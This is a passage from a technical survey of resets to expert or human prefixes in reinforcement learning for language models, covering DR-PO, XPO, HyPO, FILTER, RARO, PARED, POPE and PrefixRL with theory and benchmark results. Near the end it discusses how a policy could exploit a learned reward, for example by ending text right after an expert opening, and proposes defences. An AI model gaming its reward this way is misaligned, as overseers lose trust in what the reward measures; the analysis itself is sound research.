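Peng and colleagues also tried prefixes of good reasoning on the same harmful requests. The resulting model was less safe than one trained with no prefixes. They conclude that the model could earn its reward by following the safe opening and never had to learn to correct an unsafe one. Their algorithm also discards any prompt for which all the rollouts score well, so a very helpful opening can remove a prompt from training. In summarization, a good opening does not guarantee a high score, because the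 model can still finish the summary badly.

The best share of prefixed attempts also differed from DR-PO's, which was 100%. Safety rose as Peng and colleagues gave more of the harmful requests a flawed opening, then fell when all of them had one, though it stayed above the level without prefixes. They found that a model trained only on flawed openings did not learn to start reasoning safely on its own. In DR-PO, the prefix is a good opening for the model to write itself.

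## Is exploration what holds preference optimization back?

Resets help most when nearly every attempt gets zero reward. Preference training rarely has this problem, because the reward model scores every finished response. Suppose a policy writes four summaries of a post, and they score 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6. The mean is 1.2, so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.4 before dividing by the standard deviation. The policy gets a learning signal even if all four summaries are poor, whereas four wrong answers to a maths problem would all score 0 and provide no signal.

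The SFT model is also reasonably good before any reinforcement learning. In the TL;DR experiment by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's summary to the human one on almost a third of posts.

Graded scores let a policy move far from its starting point in small steps. PPO ended that experiment with an average KL divergence of 16.32 from the SFT model, so a typical PPO summary was about 12 million times as likely under the trained policy as under the SFT model. Part of that ratio reflects PPO producing one wording where the SFT model would vary. Still, one pass over the training set has only 117,000 posts, so PPO is unlikely to have reached this policy by sampling such summaries from the SFT model. Instead, it made slightly better summaries more probable, sampled from the updated policy and repeated the process.

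A policy can get stuck even with a graded reward. If every small change to its usual summaries lowers the score, it won't find a very different kind of summary that would score higher. Starting from a prefix of a human-written summary could lead it to that kind. So preference training could still have an exploration problem, but a milder one than in the combination lock.

The purpose of exploration also matters. A policy can explore to find text that the existing reward model scores highly, or to produce unfamiliar text for people to judge, so that their judgments can be used to improve the reward model. DR-PO does only the first, since its reward model stays fixed. More searching does not always help, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

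### Responses that the base model rarely writes

The theoretical case for exploration comes from Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They study online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, asks a person or another model which is better, and retrains on all the pairs so far. Their counterexample has only two possible responses. If the base model almost never writes the better one, online DPO doesn't sample it, nobody compares it with anything, and its probability never rises. With some fixed probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the KL-penalized objective for as many as

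$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. For $\beta = 0.01$ this is about 134,000 rounds. For $\beta = 0.05$, the coefficient that Chang and colleagues used, it is only six. A wider range of rewards has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$, so the two settings are not exactly comparable, but the obstacle is clearly severe only when the KL penalty is weak.

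Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Minimizing the extra term makes the responses $\tilde y_i$, which come from the base model, less probable. This moves probability towards responses that the base model rarely writes. The number of comparisons XPO needs then depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the policies in the class, rather than on how well the base model covers them. In the two-response example, choosing each response half the time gives a coverage constant of at most 2. For long texts, even the best distribution may cover a flexible policy class badly. The only general limit on the constant is the number of possible texts, which is about $10^{249}$ for 53 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

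In practice, XPO improved only slightly on ordinary iterative DPO, which samples without an exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9.1% to 27.3% with DPO and to 29.4% with XPO, so most of the improvement came without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, DPO reached 24.9% and XPO 27.2%. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between random seeds, so XPO's lead could be chance.

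Xie and colleagues classify DR-PO as a passive method that needs a base model with good coverage. This description fits DR-PO's theorem but may not fit its experiments, where people wrote the prefixes.

Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm generates separately from the scores it requests. Their algorithm SpannerSampling draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. The base model's coverage affects how many samples the algorithm needs, but not how many scores. Their lower bound shows that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable for algorithms that sample whole responses. With a fixed reward model, scoring takes little compute, so most of the compute goes to generation, which resets might reduce.

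They also proved a limit on exploration bonuses such as XPO's, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. If a method obtains scores only for complete responses sampled from policies in the class it trains, then in the worst case it cannot be efficient in both the number of scores and the amount of computation, even for a simplified model with one trainable layer. The theorem does not cover responses that begin with a stored prefix, so it does not rule out an advantage for DR-PO.

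Their lower bound on sampling uses a problem in which a policy must find one hidden response to earn a high reward. Summarization is probably much easier because its scores are graded.

### Online samples can help without exploration

PPO usually beats DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to online sampling keeping PPO close to the base model, rather than to PPO finding better responses. Suppose the base model writes responses A and B equally often and never writes C. The preference data then contain only A and B. A policy that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C the remaining 10% has the same DPO loss as one that writes A and B 50% of the time each, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. But the first policy's KL divergence from the base model is infinite. An online method would soon sample C and be penalized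 for it.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even if the rewards it implies are nearly exact on the base model's responses. This failure can be ruled out only if the base model covers every possible policy. Online training only needs the base model to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of it, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy in that region. If learned rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the divergence is at most 40. As with DR-PO's theorem, the coverage constant inside such a region can still be enormous.

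They tested this with HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on text the policy has just written. No reward model scores this text, so the penalty doesn't teach the policy which responses are better. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Some of the benefit of online sampling therefore comes from keeping the policy near the base model. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had in similar experiments by Gao and colleagues. Staying near the base model cannot explain DR-PO's lead over PPO, because PPO also samples online and uses the same penalty.

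### Is judging easier than writing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model gets all its information about human preferences from the labelled pairs, so using it to score new text adds no information about what people want. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and optimization is exact, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward have the same solution, so exploration has no value in this idealized case.

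In experiments on TL;DR, they still found a clear difference. For a fair comparison, they used the DPO loss for both methods and changed only the data. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. It beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data.

More samples did not explain the gap. When Swamy and colleagues added enough new posts to nearly triple the online training set, the win rate hardly changed. But this is only weak evidence that search is not the problem, because extra posts do not make the search on any one post more thorough.

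They propose that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. The labelled pairs may be enough to learn a simple judge but too few to learn a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning would then only have to search the policies that are best for some simple judge, which is a much smaller set than all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

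They also tested two cases where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. With ROUGE-L as the reward, a judge would have to know the human reference for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this case, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

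The two-word result is equally consistent with an exploration problem, because there is little to explore when summaries are only two words long. The ROUGE-L result is better evidence for the proposal, because the advantage disappeared even though those summaries were not shortened to two words.

This explains why PPO and DR-PO both beat DPO, but not why DR-PO beats PPO, since those two used the same reward model. Subtracting the KL penalty from the average rewards that Chang and colleagues report leaves about 0.35 for PPO and 0.68 for DR-PO. Both methods were maximizing this quantity, so there was a better policy that PPO did not find. A lack of exploration is one possible reason.

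### What else could explain DR-PO's lead?

Chang and colleagues write that resets help with both exploration and credit assignment, but their experiments do not separate the two effects. At least four other explanations are possible.

Shorter rollouts have less noisy scores. A score depends on every token the policy samples, so when a person has written the first half of a response, only the second half adds noise. If each token added the same amount of independent noise, this would halve the variance, which would help as much as doubling the number of rollouts. Two control runs could test this explanation. One is PPO from the prompt with batches twice as large. The other resets to prefixes that the current policy has just written, with the same lengths as the human ones. Neither gives the policy access to text it would not find by itself, so if either matched DR-PO, lower noise could explain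 DR-PO's advantage without any saving in exploration.

Resets also shift training towards late tokens. With a 30-token reference and a 53-token response, the last 23 tokens make up 43% of the tokens PPO trains on and about 61% of those DR-PO trains on. If the SFT model already begins summaries well but usually ends them badly, this shift alone could help. Giving late tokens the same extra weight in ordinary PPO would test this. Another test would be to cut finished summaries in half and have each model complete the other's openings. If DR-PO's endings score as well after PPO's openings as after its own, the improvement is in the endings. If DR-PO's openings score better whichever model finishes them, it has learned to begin differently, which would be better evidence that resets led it to new kinds of summary.

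Credit assignment is harder for early tokens. PPO estimates advantages by combining the final score with the value network's predictions. Under the settings in this experiment, the direct weight of the score falls by 5% for each token before the end. The score has 46% of its full weight for a token 15 steps from the end but only 8% for a token 50 steps from the end, whose advantage estimate otherwise depends on the value network. Starting partway through a response removes many of the tokens with the weakest direct signal. To test whether this explains the difference, one could keep PPO's starting points and replace the value network with the average score of several fresh completions from each position. If PPO then matched the method with resets, better credit assignment would be enough to explain the difference.

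Finally, DR-PO makes more use of the human summaries, whose openings give the policy details that a person thought important. The 2024 experiments lack a control that runs PPO with an added SFT loss on the same human prefixes. This control would test whether the summaries are just as useful as examples to imitate.

The 2023 experiments provide a rough test of these explanations. Like DR-PO, PPO++ had shorter rollouts, relatively more training on late tokens and easier credit assignment, but its prefixes came from the SFT model. With resets in 60% of attempts, its win rate on TL;DR was only 0.7 points above PPO's. DR-PO gained 5.8 points in its single run with 50% human prefixes. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and judges, but it suggests that the source of the prefix matters more than shortening the rollout.

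If so, the most useful missing run is PPO with the SFT loss on human prefixes. If DR-PO still won, the next step would be to sample 100 summaries of each post from the SFT model and record the best reward. If DR-PO wins because resets save exploration, its lead over PPO should be largest on posts where even the best of the 100 summaries scores poorly. The number of rollouts PPO needs to match a given DR-PO score should also grow faster than the length of the summaries.

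## Do resets help when the reward is itself learned from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning runs a new search for each new reward, so any reduction in attempts per search is multiplied by the number of rewards. If 100 searches each took a million attempts, as in the 20-press lock, and resets cut that to 40 attempts each, the total would fall from 100 million to 4,000.

The searches don't necessarily get easier in later rounds. In the tree example from Wu and colleagues' work on pessimism, the spurious leaf can move between rounds, so a learner that found it last time has to search for it again.

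Resets to expert states won't find the spurious leaf either, but the learner can ignore it. The learner only has to do about as well as the expert under each reward in turn, as long as the outer loop's choices of reward are, on average, nearly as good as the best single reward in hindsight. The average policy then does about as well as the expert under every candidate reward, including the true one. The usual proofs assume that the inner loop finds the best policy for each reward, but resets only make the learner competitive with the expert, who may do badly under a temporary reward that is still wrong. Swamy and colleagues concluded in an early draft of their 2023 paper that resets would not work in such an inner loop, but later proved the opposite.

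### NRMM and FILTER

Each round of No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), the single-policy method mentioned earlier, has four steps:

1. Let the latest policy finish attempts from random expert states, after one random action in each.
2. Run the latest policy from the ordinary start as well, and choose the reward function that best separates these complete attempts from the expert's.
3. Add up that reward over each continuation from step 1, and store the total with the starting state and the random action.
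4. Train the policy to prefer actions with high totals, using the stored data from all rounds so far.

A more obvious design would drop the complete attempts in step 2 and compare the learner's ending with the expert's ending from the same state. Swamy and colleagues found that this worked less well and proved it is noisier. Endings from different starting points overlap, so the same late rewards are counted many times. If rewards at different steps vary independently, the comparison of endings has 26 times the variance at a horizon of 53 steps.

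FILTER adds ordinary starts to NRMM. With probability $\alpha$ an attempt begins in an expert state, and otherwise it begins where the finished policy will begin. Its guarantee is the smaller of two bounds:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \min\big(\bar\varepsilon H^2,\; \bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}} H\big)$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average error from expert states and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ is the average error from ordinary starts. In the earlier cliff example, these are 0.001 and 0.1 over 100 steps. Both bounds equal 10 points, so mixing does not improve the guarantee for that policy. But it gives training a better chance to fix the policy, because with $\alpha = 0.5$ about half the attempts pass through the dangerous first step, compared with one in 100 under NRMM. Swamy and colleagues could prove little more, since one can infer little about the error on either kind of starting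 point from a low error on a mixture of both.

### Simulated robots and mazes

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five simulated tasks with attempts of up to 1,000 steps. In three, a simulated body has to run or hop, and in the other two, a four-legged "ant" has to cross a large maze. On the running and hopping tasks, 25 demonstrations are enough for behavioural cloning to match the expert, so Swamy and colleagues made these tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. They added no random actions to the demonstrations.

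The paper compared two versions of FILTER against behavioural cloning and against the same inverse reinforcement learning method without resets, using ten runs of each. Both versions outperformed both alternatives on four of the five tasks, and they found good policies in fewer steps than the method without resets. The paper shows this speed-up in learning curves but doesn't give a factor for it.

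The curves count only the steps that train the policy, 5,000 per round. Each round also collects four complete attempts for the reward update, which can add another 4,000 steps. FILTER needs these separate attempts because an attempt that starts from an expert state doesn't include the learner's own early steps. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can reuse its training attempts for the reward update, but Swamy and colleagues made the baseline collect separate ones too, for a fair comparison. FILTER would save fewer steps compared with a baseline that reuses its attempts.

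On the running tasks, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better than always resetting, and a schedule that lowered $\alpha$ during training did no better. In the mazes, always resetting worked best. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a runner has to learn to accelerate before it can match the expert's stride, whereas the main difficulty in a maze is exploration. Pretraining may also contribute, since the maze policies began with 10,000 steps of behavioural cloning and the paper lists no such step for the runners. A policy that can already handle the start of an episode has less need to practise it, which would also fit DR-PO getting its best result with 100% resets after SFT.

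A learner can also use the expert's states without starting from them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) adds expert steps to the replay buffer, the stored experience the inner loop trains on, and uses the expert's next action to improve the value estimates. On four simulated running and hopping tasks, the learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 to 18 times faster.

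Some of the benefit of resets might therefore come from training more often on expert states. This probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, because in the mazes both FILTER and its baseline already trained on a buffer of expert steps, and FILTER still did better on at least one maze. Wu and colleagues explain that even with expert steps in its buffer, a learner in the tree may try every other branch before it learns that those branches are worthless.

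### Where do language-model systems start their rollouts?

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mostly avoid rollouts. Their main method, offline IQLearn, trains on expert text with the loss

$$\lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $v$ is an estimated value and $s'$ is the state after token $a$. The last term is the SFT loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that the network implicitly gives the token, and the penalty on its square links each token to the value of what follows. The method therefore trains at every expert prefix but never samples a continuation from one. Compared with SFT, it gave small improvements in task performance and more varied text.

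Adding the model's own samples improved variety further but hardly changed performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model that only appends tokens can't return to the expert's path after a mistake. In a toy problem, online training beat offline training by more than 11% in success rate when the learner could correct its mistakes, and by much less when it couldn't. This argument applies better to one-sentence summaries than to long reasoning, where a model can write that a step was wrong and try another.

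*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which learns its reward from expert answers and starts every rollout at the question, without resets. One language model acts as both a policy that reasons and answers and a critic that tries to tell the policy's answer from an expert's. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 2.0% accuracy to 54.4% and learned to backtrack from failed combinations. SFT reached 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with an automatic check reached 57.7%. On the DeepMath problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a checker and 66.2% with a checker.

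These results suggest that the search in inverse reinforcement learning on text is not always hopeless. RARO also keeps the same policy throughout and updates it together with the critic, so there is no series of complete searches for resets to shorten. The multiplication at the start of this section applies only to methods that start a new search for each reward.

RARO couldn't simply use expert prefixes, because its demonstrations contain answers without the reasoning behind them. A prefix of the answer would come after the reasoning, which is where the policy has to search. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, whose demonstrations include expert reasoning that could be cut into prefixes. R-AIRL learns a reward for individual tokens or for whole solutions, but its rollouts,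 like RARO's, start at the prompt. With the best reward setting for each case, it beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On grade-school mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with a reward for the whole solution and 38.4% with a reward for each token, compared with 70.1% for SFT.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, which learns a reward from eight properties of a complete response, such as helpfulness and length. PARED also samples responses starting from the prompt. Applying it after SFT raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against the original chat model from 79.0% to 85.8%. *AIRL-S* (2025) learns a reward for reasoning steps from solutions with correct answers, and samples solutions to each question from the policy.

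*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to a dataset reset. It splits a stronger model's solution into steps and rewards the policy for producing a step similar to the stronger model's, so the policy presumably continues from that model's earlier steps. However, the reward is a fixed measure of similarity, not a learned one.

None of these systems combined expert prefixes with a learned reward. MaliGAN and the "teacher helping" experiments by Press and colleagues did so in 2017, but with small text generators that had little or no pretraining. For modern language models, one has to infer the likely effect from experiments with other aims.

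### Scoring a text with two authors

A reset produces a text that the expert began and the model finished. A reward model or discriminator trained only on single-author texts may score it incorrectly. DR-PO has the same problem, and nobody appears to have measured the error directly in either setting.

An error in the learned reward does no harm if it adds the same amount to every rollout from a prefix. For example, the reward might be one point too high for every text with an expert opening. GRPO removes the extra point by subtracting the group's mean, and PPO's value network can learn to predict it from the prefix. Errors are harmful when they change which ending scores higher or make the difference between endings too small to detect.

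A discriminator can easily miss that difference. Suppose the policy begins every answer with a stock phrase that the expert never begins with. The discriminator can then tell their answers apart by the first few words and learn nothing about endings. Given an expert opening, it would rate every continuation as the expert's work.

A discriminator that has learned something about endings can still give a weak signal. PARED's reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a response is the expert's. Suppose two endings have log-odds of 0 and 1, so their rewards differ by 0.38. If an expert opening adds 4 to both log-odds, the rewards differ by only 0.011. R-AIRL uses the log-odds as the reward, so the difference would stay at 1. Dividing PARED's rewards by the group's standard deviation would also restore the scale, but it would magnify any noise in the scores.

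Stopping early is another risk. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that adversarial training on text can teach a policy to end its response immediately if rewards are negative, or to write up to the length limit if they are positive. If the policy stops immediately after a long expert prefix, the expert has written almost all of the text. A discriminator that relies on style might score this fragment higher than a text the policy tried to finish.

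Fanconi and colleagues argue that labelling all expert text as good and all model text as bad teaches the discriminator to recognize the source by its style instead of judging the quality of the reasoning. They therefore labelled model solutions as good if the final answer matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples.

They also inserted single errors into otherwise correct model solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the token-level reward. The drop was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, which is 24 to 48 percentage points above chance. So a learned reward can respond to a local error. But a model-written ending after a dataset prefix is a much larger change than one wrong number, and the altered solutions did not switch authors partway through.

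R-AIRL's setup would allow a direct test of how well the learned reward judges solutions that an expert starts and the policy finishes. One could cut expert solutions at several points, sample endings from the policy, and measure how often the reward ranks a correct ending above an incorrect one. The difference between this rate and the rate for solutions the policy writes entirely from the prompt would give the error due to mixed authorship.

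### Comparing endings that share a beginning

The obvious remedy is to train the discriminator on mixed texts too, pairing each with the complete expert text that supplied its opening. The discriminator can then tell the two apart only by their endings. This should help because it removes the stock-phrase shortcut. RARO offers some indirect support. Its critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's answer to the same question. When the critic instead judged one answer at a time, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. A shared opening would match the two texts even more closely than a shared question does.

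Resetting to a dataset prefix would also cause a problem that Cai and colleagues describe to appear sooner. As the policy's answers approach the expert's, the critic can no longer tell them apart, so its choices become random and the reward becomes noisy. If 25 of 30 tokens are identical, this may happen early in training. RARO lets the critic output a tie, and without this option accuracy fell to 38.6%.

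Telling model endings from expert endings is also a different task from ranking several model endings, which the policy update requires. In PARED, the discriminator scored an expert response above a model response 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. But when it was used to pick the best of 16 responses from the same model, its choice won only 58% of decided comparisons with a random one. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 responses were too alike for selection to help much. Endings that share a long opening would probably be even more alike.

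Swamy and colleagues' result on the noise in comparing endings also counts against this remedy, but it may not apply to text. Their reward sums separate scores for each state and action, while RARO and PARED score a response as a whole.

### When the reward keeps changing

Expert prefixes remain sensible starting points when the reward changes, because the aim in every round is to do as well as the expert. This is a clear advantage over starting points that training selected because they led to high scores under an earlier reward, which may be useless under the new one.

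The critic can also forget, so RARO trains it on a mixture of new and old answers. Without the old ones, accuracy on DeepMath dropped to 35.4%, the largest loss from removing any component. With resets, the old examples would need to include mixed texts as well as complete answers.

Refitting the reward may fail to correct the faults that resets expose if it uses only attempts from the ordinary start, as FILTER does. In ordinary adversarial training, a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward produces examples of it, and the next discriminator learns to reject them. But if a language model learned a trick that works only after an expert opening, such as ending the text immediately, attempts from the ordinary start would never contain it. The trick would then keep earning reward, and the update could spread it through the shared weights to texts the model writes entirely itself.

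Swamy and colleagues suggest training two discriminators, one on text generated from the prompt alone and one on text generated from dataset prefixes, and giving the policy the lower of the two scores. The second discriminator would have examples of how the policy exploits the learned reward after a reset, while the first would still check the beginnings that the model writes itself.

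## Can prefixes make unsolvable reasoning problems trainable?

Hard problems with automatically checked answers are the closest language-model equivalent of the combination lock, because every attempt may score zero, so resets should help most on them. Two papers from early 2026, which share an author, tested this. One took its prefixes from solutions written by people, and the other took them from correct solutions that a model had found by repeated sampling.

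### Why training stalls

If the policy solves a problem $x$ with probability $p$, the exact gradient of its expected reward is

$$\nabla J(x) = p \;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, this gradient is small, and most groups of eight responses produce no update, because all eight fail 99.2% of the time and every advantage is then zero. On average, it takes 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one group that contains a correct answer. At 8,000 tokens per attempt, that is eight million tokens for one useful update.

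Models often fail every attempt at a training problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in the training set DAPO-MATH-17K, with 32 attempts at each. Many training systems discard a problem's attempts when all of them are wrong, which avoids useless updates but teaches the model nothing about that problem.

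A prefix raises $p$. On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) measured an average reward of 0.091 without a prefix and 0.790 with a full solution as the prefix. On five hard problems, Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key idea, such as the choice of a particular lemma, and then jumped.

### Remedies that do not use prefixes

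Qu and colleagues tried simpler ways to get training started before they used prefixes. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved in 128 attempts, each limited to 32,000 tokens.

The first experiment added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The model solved about as many problems as it did with ordinary training, but its token choices became more and more random, and it never recovered.

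Qu and colleagues next loosened the clipping, so that one update could raise a token's probability further. This should help the model learn more from a rare success, but its outputs became more random and it solved no more problems. They explain that one gradient step cannot make a very unlikely solution likely. The step takes probability from the model's usual tokens and gives some of it to words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which many continuations can follow.

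Qu and colleagues also trained directly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If one of eight answers is correct and $k = 4$, their formula gives the correct answer a reward of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.21, to encourage variety. If all eight are wrong, every reward is zero and training stalls as before. Larger values of $k$ consistently gave worse results. They attribute this partly to a smaller gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, but that explanation is incomplete, because in this example the gap is larger at $k = 4$ (0.29) than at $k = 1$ (0.125).

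Finally, they mixed in easier problems, hoping the model would learn skills it could combine on the hard ones. They trained on 256 hard problems and 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first, then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. When the easier problems were ones the model solved about 60% of the time, it learned to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

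### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute this last result to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. In ray interference, training improves the policy mainly where it already earns reward, which can slow or reverse progress elsewhere.

When the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the signal from a problem scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that problem. This is 0.21 for a problem the model solves 30% of the time and about 0.001, or 210 times smaller, for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Both problems update the same weights, so the easier one largely determines the direction of the update. If that update makes a correct answer to the harder problem even less likely, nothing counteracts the change until the model happens to sample a correct answer.

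To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained a model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. In one run the easy problem was closely related to the hard one, measured by the similarity of their text embeddings, and in another it was unrelated. The model's initial success rate was similar on both easy problems.

Trained on the hard problem alone, the model received no reward until it succeeded once by luck, and then it learned quickly. Adding the unrelated easy problem slowed training considerably. The effect of adding the related problem is unclear. According to the paper's text, it slightly sped up training, but according to the figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Training was fastest when the added problem was a version of the hard problem that included part of its solution. This run also needed the fewest attempts at the hard problem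 itself.

### POPE: borrowing the start of a human solution

This last version is called privileged on-policy exploration (POPE). For each hard problem, POPE takes a short prefix of a human-written solution, normally the shortest of several candidate prefixes from which the starting model solves the problem at least once. It then trains the model on equal numbers of problems with and without a prefix, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. POPE never uses the human text as a training target.

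POPE puts the prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it ends. The model therefore starts a new response, in which it can restate or reconsider the prefix. This makes POPE closer to giving a hint than to a strict reset, in which the model would continue the prefix as its own unfinished response.

The results below are for problems without guidance. The hard set is the set of training problems. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions whose 2025 problems served as separate tests. HMMT is usually considered harder.

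| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Hard + 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
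| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

Without easy problems, guidance raised pass@16 on the hard set by almost ten points but pass@1 by only two. The model found answers to more problems but did not solve them reliably. With 1,000 easy problems, guidance raised pass@1 from 2.2% to 14.0%.

Ordinary training raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6% on problems that were supposed to be out of reach. The selection rule helps explain this, because it admitted many problems that were very hard for the model but not impossible. A model that solves a problem 0.57% of the time, the starting average on this set, fails 128 attempts in a row almost half the time. At that rate, about one in 22 groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer, which is enough to get training started.

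The easy problems may have done so much harm partly because they took attempts away from the hard ones, not only because of interference. If the training code drew prompts uniformly, the 256 hard problems would receive about 20% of the attempts when mixed with 1,000 easy ones. POPE adds a guided copy of each hard problem, which raises the share to 34%. Some of POPE's advantage could therefore come from more practice on the hard problems. Adding a second unguided copy of each hard problem would test this. The two-problem experiment avoids this ambiguity because it also compares the methods at the same number of attempts at the hard problem.

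Guidance helped most on the competitions with the hardest problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, it barely changed pass@1 on AIME, but on HMMT it raised pass@1 by three points and pass@16 by ten. Without the easy problems, the gain on AIME was 3.5 points, or about one extra problem, since AIME has only 30 problems a year.

### PrefixRL: reusing the model's own rare successes

Setlur and colleagues take their prefixes from correct solutions that a language model has already produced. Their method, PrefixRL, maximizes

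$$\sum_{x_{\text{pre}} \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pre}})}\big[r(x_{\text{pre}}, y)\big] \;+\; \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the original problems, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ contains the same problems with prefixes attached, and $r$ is the verifiable reward. Each problem appears once without a prefix and three times with one, so 75% of the training problems have a prefix. The right proportion is an open question, since POPE uses 50% and *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), which takes prefixes from a weaker model, uses 20%.

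For the main experiment, Setlur and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-instruct to write long chains of reasoning. They chose 1,000 problems that this model had failed in all 512 attempts. For each problem, they sampled until they had one correct solution, then cut it at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained the model using REINFORCE with eight attempts per problem.

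The strongest baseline first fine-tuned the model on the same correct solutions and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute, even counting the search for the solutions. At equal compute, its final accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was more than 45 percentage points higher. With Qwen3-4B-instruct, the advantage was 30 points. In ordinary reinforcement learning, increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 64 led to only slow progress.

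The Llama model also improved on problems outside its training set. Its pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. On AIME, PrefixRL beat the strongest baseline at equal compute by 12 points, and its lead over competitors grew with the number of samples, reaching 28 points at pass@64. Training therefore did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

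Ordinary training improved performance on a small group of problems, probably those with a lucky early success, but not on most of the others. PrefixRL improved performance on a much larger share, which fits the ray interference explanation. It also produced fewer groups in which every answer was wrong on problems without prefixes, so practice with prefixes was helping the model start solutions on its own.

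### What the theorems guarantee

Under Theorem 3.2, every policy that maximizes the PrefixRL objective, which adds prefixed problems to training, also maximizes success from the prompt alone. The theorem assumes that every stored solution is correct and that some policy in the class writes exactly these solutions with probability 1.

No policy can score more than 1 on any problem, with or without a prefix, and the policy that writes the stored solutions scores 1 on all of them. A policy that maximizes the sum must therefore score 1 on every problem, including those without prefixes.

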